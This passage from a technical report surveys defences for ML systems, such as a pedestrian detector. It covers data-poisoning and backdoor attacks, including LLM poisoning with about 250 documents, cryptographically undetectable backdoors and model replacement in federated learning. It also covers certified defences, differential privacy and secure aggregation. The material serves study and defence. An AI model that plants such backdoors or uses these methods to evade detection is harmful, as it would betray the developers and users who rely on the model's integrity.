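*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the near-constant number, using a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength an attacker needs grows as *π*^(−1/2), where *π* is the poisoned share of the data, if the features the neuron responds to are fixed, but only as *π*^(−1/4) if the neuron can adapt them. With adaptation, diluting the poison 10,000-fold requires a trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100 times. The required strength still rises with dilution, so the model cannot fully explain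 a constant number.

These experiments weaken the argument that a small amount of poisoned data is harmless if the clean dataset is large enough. However, none of them involved training a pedestrian detector, and the figure of 250 documents does not convert to a number of street images.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that outsources training faces a stronger attacker, because the trainer controls the whole process. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave two kinds of construction that such a trainer could use to hide a backdoor. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can detect it.

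One kind of backdoor works on any model and uses a digital signature scheme. The trainer adds a check for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount or slight changes in pixel brightness. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ without forging a signature. Someone who examines the model's internals might still notice the added check.

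The other hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden in two simple kinds of model that rely on randomly generated features. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and the other that a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data is hard to detect.

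The second result does not cover modern pedestrian detectors, because they learn their features during training. Neither result shows that any existing model has a backdoor, or that someone who can only poison data could plant an undetectable one. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The first result matters more to a safety engineer, because it means that no amount of input-output testing can rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted trainer.

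Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that favours the defender when an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If such an attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggers from normal inputs, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it by poisoning. However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and a manufacturer that does not suspect a backdoor has none. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

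### A certified defence: Deep Partition Aggregation

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one that works by voting:

1. A hash function assigns each training image to one of *k* groups, using only the image and its label.
2. Engineers train a separate submodel on each group.
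3. The submodels vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one training image changes one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 submodels classify part of a camera image, and 160 vote for "pedestrian" and 90 for "background". One poisoned image can switch at most one vote from "pedestrian" to "background", which cuts the lead by two. The prediction therefore stays "pedestrian" with up to (160 − 90) / 2 = 35 poisoned images if a 125–125 tie counts as "pedestrian", or 34 if it counts as "background". Altering an existing image removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different group, so the guarantee covers only 17 altered images.

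The guarantee is that poisoned data within the limit has not changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee also applies to inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects against backdoors only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

Accuracy drops substantially because each submodel trains on a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, show this drop. The last column gives the number of added or removed images the vote can tolerate while still classifying half of the test images correctly.

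| Submodels | Images per submodel (average) | Accuracy of one submodel | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None: accuracy is below half |

Using more submodels raises the maximum number of training-data changes that the method can be guaranteed to tolerate, which is half the number of submodels. But it also makes each submodel weaker, so their predictions differ more often and the winning prediction has a smaller margin. On German traffic signs, 50 submodels reached 89.2% accuracy and tolerated 20 changes. If the attacker can change only labels, every submodel can learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 250 submodels, this version reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 124 changed labels.

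A general defence much better than the voting method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, the method's robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible when its submodels learn as efficiently as possible from little data. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data, the method would need at least 500 submodels, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the text.

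### Filtering, trigger search and inspection of activations

Without a certificate, defenders can look for poisoned examples in the dataset, a trigger in the finished model, or unusual activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Recent evidence on these methods comes from different models and attacks, so it does not show how they compare.

Dataset filtering has to catch most of the poison. In Souly and colleagues' setting, a filter that removed 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work. If the attacker supplied 2,500 documents, the filter would have to remove 96% to leave 100. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to find nearly all the poison, and their own poison was especially hard to spot because it could be ordinary prose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, cites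 work in which simple anomaly detection failed to stop the poisoning of preference data. The semi-automatic check of KITTI's pedestrian labels also missed many errors, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

Trigger search looks for an input change that produces the same unwanted output across many inputs, and it needs no access to the training data. In Kaneko's experiments, one existing search method supplied good enough examples to reconstruct trigger rules of moderate complexity, but more complex rules required more examples. Trigger search is unlikely to find a signature-based backdoor when the tester can only query the model.

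Inspecting activations can help even after deployment. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that estimates how a trigger shifts an image classifier's activations and reverses the shift as the classifier runs. For most attacks, about ten clean images were enough to estimate normal activations. The method relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious inputs, and accuracy falls as that detector wrongly flags more clean images.

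Tests may overstate how well all these defences work. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most studies poison 5% of the data or less, which is a reasonable assumption for an outside attacker, but a malicious model builder could poison far more.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check a model's actions before they take effect, because this works whatever the trigger is. Such a check suits a model that issues dangerous commands, but a backdoored pedestrian detector causes harm by failing to report a person. The check would then need another way to detect the person, such as a separate sensor with its own software.

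## Differential privacy in training

A model's weights can reveal its training examples. Training with differential privacy provably limits how much the weights reveal about any single example. It also lowers accuracy, especially on rare examples, which for a pedestrian detector are often the dangerous ones.

### What a trained model can leak

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a paragraph or a photograph, and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Models usually fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, so an unusually small error on the record suggests that it was in the training data. But some records are easy for any model, so the strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

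Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to attack language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example not used in training; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had made one pass through a dataset of the usual size, but reached 0.797 for a model that had made ten passes. Detectors often make many passes over a small dataset, so they may be more exposed to such attacks, although these experiments covered only text.

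An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening words of a novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. This case is extreme because a bestseller's text probably appears many times in the training data. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less of the text.

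A record can be vulnerable to membership inference but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But extracting even the easiest of them with a 90% chance of success would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. Membership alone can still be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

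### The definition, read with numbers

A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ in one record, and for any set *E* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The probabilities come from random choices during training, mainly added noise. For example, *E* could contain every set of weights that would convince an attacker that a certain photograph was in the dataset. If δ is zero and ε is small, training is almost as likely to produce such weights without the photograph as with it, so they are poor evidence that it was there. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other record.

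By Bayes' rule, ε limits how certain an attacker can become that a record was in the training data. Seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so the final probability is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
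| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall well short of them. But at ε = 8, the proof alone rules out very little.

The other parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

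### How DP-SGD trains a model

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training works through batches of examples. For each batch, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would change the model's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. DP-SGD changes this procedure so that no single example can move the weights far:

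1. The program draws a random batch, including each example with a small fixed probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient *g* for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by multiplying *g* by the smaller of 1 and *C*/‖*g*‖, where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier.
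5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.
6. A privacy accountant, a program that tracks the total privacy loss, updates ε for the chosen δ. Training stops before ε exceeds the budget.

If *C* is 1, clipping leaves an ordinary street image's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged but shrinks an unusual image's gradient from length 10 to length 1. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether either image was in the batch. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch reduces its effect on the average gradient.

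The accountant calculates a lower ε when examples are sampled at random, because an example reveals nothing in the steps that leave it out. The result also depends on how tight a bound the accounting method can prove. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) applied two accounting methods to the same training set-up of 10,000 steps. One put ε below 3.43 and the other below 1.96. The model would leak the same amount in both cases, but the second method proves a stronger limit.

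The privacy budget has to cover every model trained on the same data. A pipeline that retrains the detector monthly on the same street images, at ε = 2 each time, could reach ε = 24 in a year by simple addition. A tighter accounting method would give a smaller total, but it would still grow with each retraining. Trial runs used to choose training settings also use up budget, and developers often leave them out of the total.

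### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, in September 2025. The announcement calls it the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). Its guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

According to the technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), the dataset holds 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. On the most pessimistic reading, that would allow about one sequence to leak in full. However, Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, and the same model could be reported with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

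Training ran for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each step to dilute the noise. This came to some 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, whereas the common rule of 20 tokens per weight would give a model of this size 20 billion. Sinha and McKenna advise developers who use differential privacy to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than they otherwise would.

The report compares VaultGemma with two models that Google and OpenAI trained without differential privacy. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

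| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Sinha and McKenna estimate that private training sets a model back roughly five years. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have nothing to do with privacy, because VaultGemma uses the data and older design of Gemma 2. The gap is widest on trivia, where answers depend on specific facts that may appear in few training sequences.

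### Why protecting a sequence does not protect a person

If a private fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma will answer questions about it much as if it had never trained on that sequence. Facts that appear in many sequences get weaker protection. The limit for *k* records together is *k*ε, again ignoring δ, which follows from applying the definition repeatedly. A passage that appears five times therefore has a limit of ε = 10, which allows an attacker's certainty to rise from 50% to more than 99.99%. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

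Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, checked whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorised text. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size, and 10.9% for the larger Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage.

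Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and a model can complete some common text without having memorised it. In one case, however, VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is practically impossible to guess. These results do not violate Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time, but they show that a finding of "no detectable memorisation" depends heavily on which text the tester chooses.

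A person's data is usually spread over many records. Someone with 50 forum posts in 50 sequences has a combined limit of ε = 100, which is too high to be a meaningful guarantee, even if the actual leakage is small. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data as one unit where developers can tell which data belongs to which user. Federated learning often makes this easier because each participant's data is already in one place.

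The detector has the same problem. If a camera takes ten images a second and a pedestrian is in view for three seconds, she appears in 30 images, and ε = 2 per image becomes ε = 60 for her. The developer could treat each recorded drive as one record, but that would not fully protect a commuter who walks past the test car every morning. Finding all of one person's images would probably require face recognition, which also raises privacy concerns.

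### When the code does not match the proof

The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example has an independent chance of entering each batch. Batch sizes therefore vary, which is awkward on hardware suited to fixed-size batches. Most developers instead shuffle the dataset and split it into equal batches, but report the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes this practice in state-of-the-art implementations.

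Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling can give a much weaker privacy guarantee than Poisson sampling. With σ = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and one pass of 10,000 steps, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. For an attacker who starts out 50% certain that an example was used in training, the limit on certainty rises from 88% to more than 99.99%. Shuffling puts each example in exactly one batch per pass, and in the worst case the results from the other batches help to reveal which batch contains a given example.

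The researchers designed the dataset and computations behind the shuffling figure to expose the weakness, so an ordinary model may leak much less. More noise also reduces the absolute difference. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling. Still, a developer who shuffles cannot claim the Poisson figure, because nobody has proved it for the program that ran.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) introduced a practical way to use Poisson sampling, which is to sample first, then pad batches that are too small and trim those that are too large. VaultGemma uses this method, and padding made up less than 2% of its batches. Correct sampling still leaves a trade-off between privacy and model usefulness. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives worst-case limits on combining the two. These limits apply to shuffling and, up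 to constant factors, to Poisson sampling.

An audit can catch some mistakes of this kind. The auditor plants a distinctive record, often called a canary, in some training runs but not others, then tries to tell the resulting models apart. Suppose the auditor's test flags 40% of the models trained on the canary and 10% of the others. The definition requires 40% ≤ e^ε × 10% + δ, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 4, or about 1.4. Real audits also allow for sampling error. If a developer claimed ε = 1 and the audit reliably showed that ε was at least 1.4, the claim would be false.

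An audit cannot prove that a privacy claim is true, because a better attack might find more leakage. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) audited small image classifiers with an added defence that scores training examples, and found that the result varied with the scoring method. Across ten methods, the lower bound on ε ranged from 0 to 1.37, while test accuracy stayed at about 71%. A bound of 0 means only that this audit detected no leakage.

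Buyers of privacy software therefore need to ask about more than ε. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226, arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid". It also describes "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database. For a trained model, useful questions include which unit ε protects, whether the sampling code matches the privacy analysis, and which earlier training runs the privacy budget covers.

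### Why rare examples lose the most

Differentially private training can make a model less safe even when the privacy guarantee is correct. Clipping and noise limit the influence of every example, but they affect rare examples more because common ones reinforce one another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of 8s in the training images from 5,851 to 500, left the other digits at about 6,000 each, and trained models with and without DP-SGD.

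| Training method | Accuracy on 8, the rare digit | Accuracy on 2, a common digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Each batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s. After 60 passes, their average gradient was still about 110 units long because the model kept getting them wrong, and clipping cut each gradient to 1. Training then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 for every weight. Clipping or noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them.

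The 8s made up less than 1% of the training images, so in a test set with the same proportions, a 20-point fall in accuracy on 8s lowers overall accuracy by about 0.2 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in photographs of faces and of wildlife. Groups on which the model trained without differential privacy was already less accurate tended to lose the most accuracy.

Newer evidence suggests that differentially private language models also make more factual errors. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims. For science articles, an automatic checker rated 39.5% of claims correct for the private model VaultGemma, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was released before the original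 articles were written. The checker's ratings often differed from those of human reviewers, but in a smaller test of private fine-tuning, the reviewers also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts and varied how often each one appeared. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 training passes, or 900 times in total. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and a larger model or dataset might give better results.

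Developers usually compensate for rare examples by repeating them or giving them more weight, but the privacy proof relies on a limit on each example's influence. An image copied ten times can influence training up to ten times as much as that limit allows. Developers can account for the extra influence, but must then add more noise or accept a larger ε. In the digit experiments, larger batches narrowed the gap but also increased ε, and longer training did not help.

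Researchers have proposed changes to DP-SGD itself. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) aims to prevent unequal accuracy losses between groups. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a later method by Esipova and colleagues, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, and their measure of harm, which is a group's accuracy without privacy minus its average accuracy with privacy. That measure is useful for assessing any remedy, but only for labelled groups.

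### Rare scenes for the pedestrian detector

None of these experiments used driving scenes, so applying their results to the detector is an inference. The same mechanism should apply, because DP-SGD clips the gradient from an unusual street image just as it clips the gradient from an unusual digit. Suppose 15 of the 2,975 CityPersons training images show someone pushing a bicycle across the road, as the woman in Tempe was doing. A batch of 256 images would contain 1.3 of them on average, fewer than the two or three 8s per batch in the digit experiment.

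The detector's developer also cannot use very large batches to reduce the effect of the noise, as Google did. A batch as large as VaultGemma's would contain 174 times as many images as the CityPersons training set. More data would help only if the developer also collected enough images of the rare scenes.

The loss might not show up in the detector's main benchmark score. At the same rate, the 500 validation images would include two or three people pushing bicycles, and the average would barely change if the detector missed all of them. The main score also excludes heavily hidden pedestrians. A safety engineer should therefore compare miss rates with and without differential privacy for each hazardous kind of scene, using enough test images of each to detect a difference.

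Developers can reduce the conflict by getting the rare scenes from people who have agreed to take part. They could train on ordinary street images with DP-SGD, then continue training without noise on staged or simulated scenes of children stepping out between parked cars. The second stage does not weaken the guarantee for the street images as long as it doesn't use them again, because differential privacy covers anything computed later from the private model. The staged scenes would get no protection, and the engineer would still have to show that a detector trained on actors also finds real children.

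## Federated learning and secure aggregation

Privacy law often stops hospitals from pooling their patients' scans, and a carmaker may not want to upload every street image that its customers' cars record. Federated learning trains one model across such separate collections. Each hospital or car, called a client, keeps its images and sends model updates to a central server, so the engineers who run the server usually can't look at the images.

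### A round of federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, repeats the same steps until the model stops improving:

1. The server sends the current weights to a group of clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client subtracts the old weights from its new ones and sends the difference, called an update, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, often giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the old weights.
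5. The server sends the new model to the clients for the next round.

Suppose one model weight is 0.50, and training at three hospitals would change it by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.09. If each hospital counts equally, the average change is 0.17 / 3, or about 0.057, so the new weight is about 0.557. The server needs only the total, 0.17, not the three separate changes.

### What an update reveals

An update can contain enough information to reconstruct the data used to compute it. For example, a neuron might multiply each pixel by a weight and add a constant, called the bias. For a single image, the gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times an error term, and the gradient for the bias is the error term. If two pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.9 and the error term is 3, the client sends 0.6, 2.7 and 3. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the pixel values.

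Simple division stops working when an update mixes several images or the network has many layers, so attackers search for the image using gradient inversion instead. They start with random noise, calculate the gradient it would produce, and keep adjusting the pixels until that gradient resembles the client's.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested gradient inversion on the object detectors YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR. They made the attack easy by using one image per update and giving the attacker the correct labels. When clients trained the detectors in the usual way, the attack recovered only noise or faint colour. It recovered faint but visible structure from YOLOv8-nano when the client trained it in inference mode, a setting meant for running finished models and not normally used to train YOLOv8.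 The network then rescales its internal values with fixed statistics instead of ones calculated from the current image, which makes the gradient easier to invert.

Small design choices affect whether the attack works on image classifiers too. It recovered recognisable content from one version of the ResNet18 network but not from another that performed the same operations in a different order.

These results are fairly reassuring for the pedestrian detector, but a failed attack does not prove that the images are safe. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company. They assumed that the server follows the protocol and has no generative model of similar images to guide its search. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes how a server that breaks the protocol can alter the weights it sends out so that a classifier's updates reveal the clients' inputs exactly,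 regardless of batch size. The attack has not yet been extended to clients that take several training steps before replying, and Valadi and colleagues note that clients can detect some tampering of this kind.

Uncertainty about data leakage can be enough to end a federated learning project. In a pilot, two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient information, and the providers did not extend the pilot.

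### Secure aggregation by hand

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the updates without seeing any single one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a widely cited protocol for it. The protocol works with whole numbers, so the three hospitals express their changes in hundredths, as 5, 3 and 9.

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it and the other subtracts it. The mask is 20 for A and B, −7 for A and C, and 4 for B and C.

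| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 − 7 | 18 |
| B | 3 | − 20 + 4 | −13 |
| C | 9 | + 7 − 4 | 12 |

The server adds 18, −13 and 12 and gets 17, the same as 5 + 3 + 9, because every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

Small masks like these would still give the server a rough idea of each update. The real protocol draws masks from a large fixed range and wraps numbers that fall outside it back around, like hours on a clock. If the range is 0 to 99, B sends 87 instead of −13, and the total of 117 wraps around to 17. Each masked number is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so the server learns nothing from one masked number alone.

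Each of a model's millions of weights needs a mask. To avoid sending long lists of masks, each pair of clients uses a key exchange to agree on a short secret seed that the server cannot calculate, and both expand the seed into the same list. Bonawitz and colleagues put the total communication for 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values at 1.73 times that of sending the updates unmasked. Each client's work grows with the number of clients, but *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a later design in which it grows much more slowly.

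### When a client drops out

Suppose C loses its connection after agreeing on masks but before sending its number. The server adds 18 and −13 and gets 5, but A and B's updates total 8. The sum is off by −3 because the masks that A and B share with C, −7 and 4, no longer cancel without C's number.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the remaining clients send their shares of C's key to the server, which recalculates C's masks and corrects the total to 8.

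This repair could expose C's private update. If C was only slow, its masked value of 12 may arrive after the server has worked out C's masks. The server could then remove them and get 12 − 7 + 4 = 9, which is C's update. A dishonest server could do this deliberately by pretending that C had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second mask that it keeps secret, and distributes shares of that mask too. If C's second mask is 30, it sends 42, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 39 instead of 9. The other clients reveal a client's key shares if it dropped out, or its second-mask shares if it delivered its number, but never both. In the version for dishonest servers, clients also sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures, so that the server cannot give them different lists. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) states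 that the protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of devices, and stays secure when an attacker controls up to a third of devices and can see everything that happens on the server.

### What a dishonest server can still do

The total can reveal an individual client's update. Suppose the updates from clients A, B and C add up to 17. If A and B collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the total and learn that C's is 9. Bonawitz and colleagues require clients to register their identities because otherwise the server could invent clients and do the same without help from real ones.

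Secure aggregation also does not control which model the server sends to clients. With enough rounds, the altered-weights attack in *Cutting Through Privacy* still recovers all the data, though it cannot always identify which client the data came from. The only robust defence its authors know of is for each client to add differential-privacy noise to its update before sending it, which lowers accuracy. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing each number in the total only if enough honest clients contributed to it, but this lets the server learn which weights each client changed.

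The server can also tamper with the model after adding up the updates, as *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out. A valid signature would not expose the change, just as it would not expose tampering by a compromised build server. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which three servers each calculate the new model and compare hashes of the results. A single cheating server produces a mismatch, but the system requires three operators who will not collude.

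### Hidden updates and the model-replacement attack

Secure aggregation hides every individual update, including harmful ones. If a fault in hospital C's software makes it send 900 instead of 9, the server receives a total of 908 instead of 17. The server may detect that the total is unusual, but it cannot identify which hospital caused the error or remove that hospital's contribution. A carefully designed malicious update may leave the total looking normal.

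*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can replace the shared model with one that performs its normal task well but contains a backdoor. The attack, called model replacement, works best when the model has almost finished training and the honest clients' updates nearly cancel out. If 100 clients take part in a round and the attacker wants to change a weight from 0.50 to 0.80, the attacker multiplies the desired change of 0.30 by 100 and sends 30. Averaging divides this by 100, so the weight becomes about 0.80. The attacker does the same for every weight.

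"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" reports that a single attacker in a single round could give the shared model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, whereas an attack that only poisoned training data needed 400. Inspecting updates would not necessarily have helped, because the attackers could train their model to look normal to a detector.

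Recent work suggests that poisoning and backdoor attacks may be less of a threat in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest clients continue training. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which several poisoning attacks became much weaker under realistic conditions.

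This reassurance may not apply to a small group of hospitals. With eight equally weighted clients, an attacker has to multiply the change by only 8, and a client that takes part in every round can renew a backdoor as it fades.

### Limiting the damage from a bad update

A server that can see the individual updates can replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. The median of 5, 3 and 9 is 5. If the participant that sent 9 sends 900 instead, the median is still 5, but the average rises from 5.7 to about 303. *SecureAFL* (2026) combines a median for each weight with a limit on the length of each update.

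Computing the median requires individual updates, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. It can also discard useful information. If C is the only client with images of snowy roads, its value of 9 may be correct, but the median discards that value just as it would discard 900. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when clients have different kinds of data. They also report that another method, Krum, which picks an update close to the others, made their attack stronger.

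Clients can instead keep their updates masked and attach a zero-knowledge proof that each one is within agreed bounds. With limits of −10 and 10, C could not produce a valid proof for 900, so the server would reject the update without learning its value. But C could still send −10 instead of 9, changing the total from 17 to −2. The proofs therefore limit the damage a client can do in one round, but they don't show whether its update is harmful. They also add computation for every client, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* judges that cryptographic protection against malicious participants is still resource-intensive for language models with billions of weights.

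A third approach is to add up the updates inside a trusted execution environment. The program can read each update, apply a median or other check, and release only the result, while clients use attestation to verify which program is running. This avoids most of the cryptographic computation, but clients have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. The program can still reject an unusual update, such as one from snowy roads, and the engineers may be unable to examine it to find out why.

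### Eight German hospitals

Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025), in *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, trained models across eight German university hospitals with 8,104 heart CT scans. The models locate features that doctors measure before replacing a narrowed heart valve through a catheter. Few scans had labels: 251 for landmarks on the valve and coronary arteries, 116 for landmarks on a wall inside the heart called the membranous septum, and 118 for calcium deposits.

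The table compares models trained at one hospital with federated models, each tested on scans from hospitals outside its training data. Lower distances are better. For calcium, the Dice score measures overlap with the human label, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Convolutional network, one hospital | Convolutional network, federated | Transformer, one hospital | Transformer, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
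| Valve and artery landmarks | 4.27 mm | 3.75 mm | 4.89 mm | 3.98 mm |
| Septum landmarks | 4.30 mm | 3.75 mm | 4.06 mm | 3.30 mm |
| Calcium deposits (Dice) | 0.644 | 0.391 | 0.466 | 0.692 |

Federated training helped in five of the six comparisons but made the convolutional network much worse at finding calcium. Results varied widely between scans, and the team could test the federated calcium models on only one unseen hospital. The transformer's error on the valve and artery landmarks fell to 3.54 mm when the team also trained it on labels that federated models had produced for the remaining scans.

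The hospitals encrypted their connections and restricted access to the server, but did not use secure aggregation or differential privacy. Tölle and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest. That assumption is reasonable for hospitals that know one another, but would not be for a fleet of privately owned cars.

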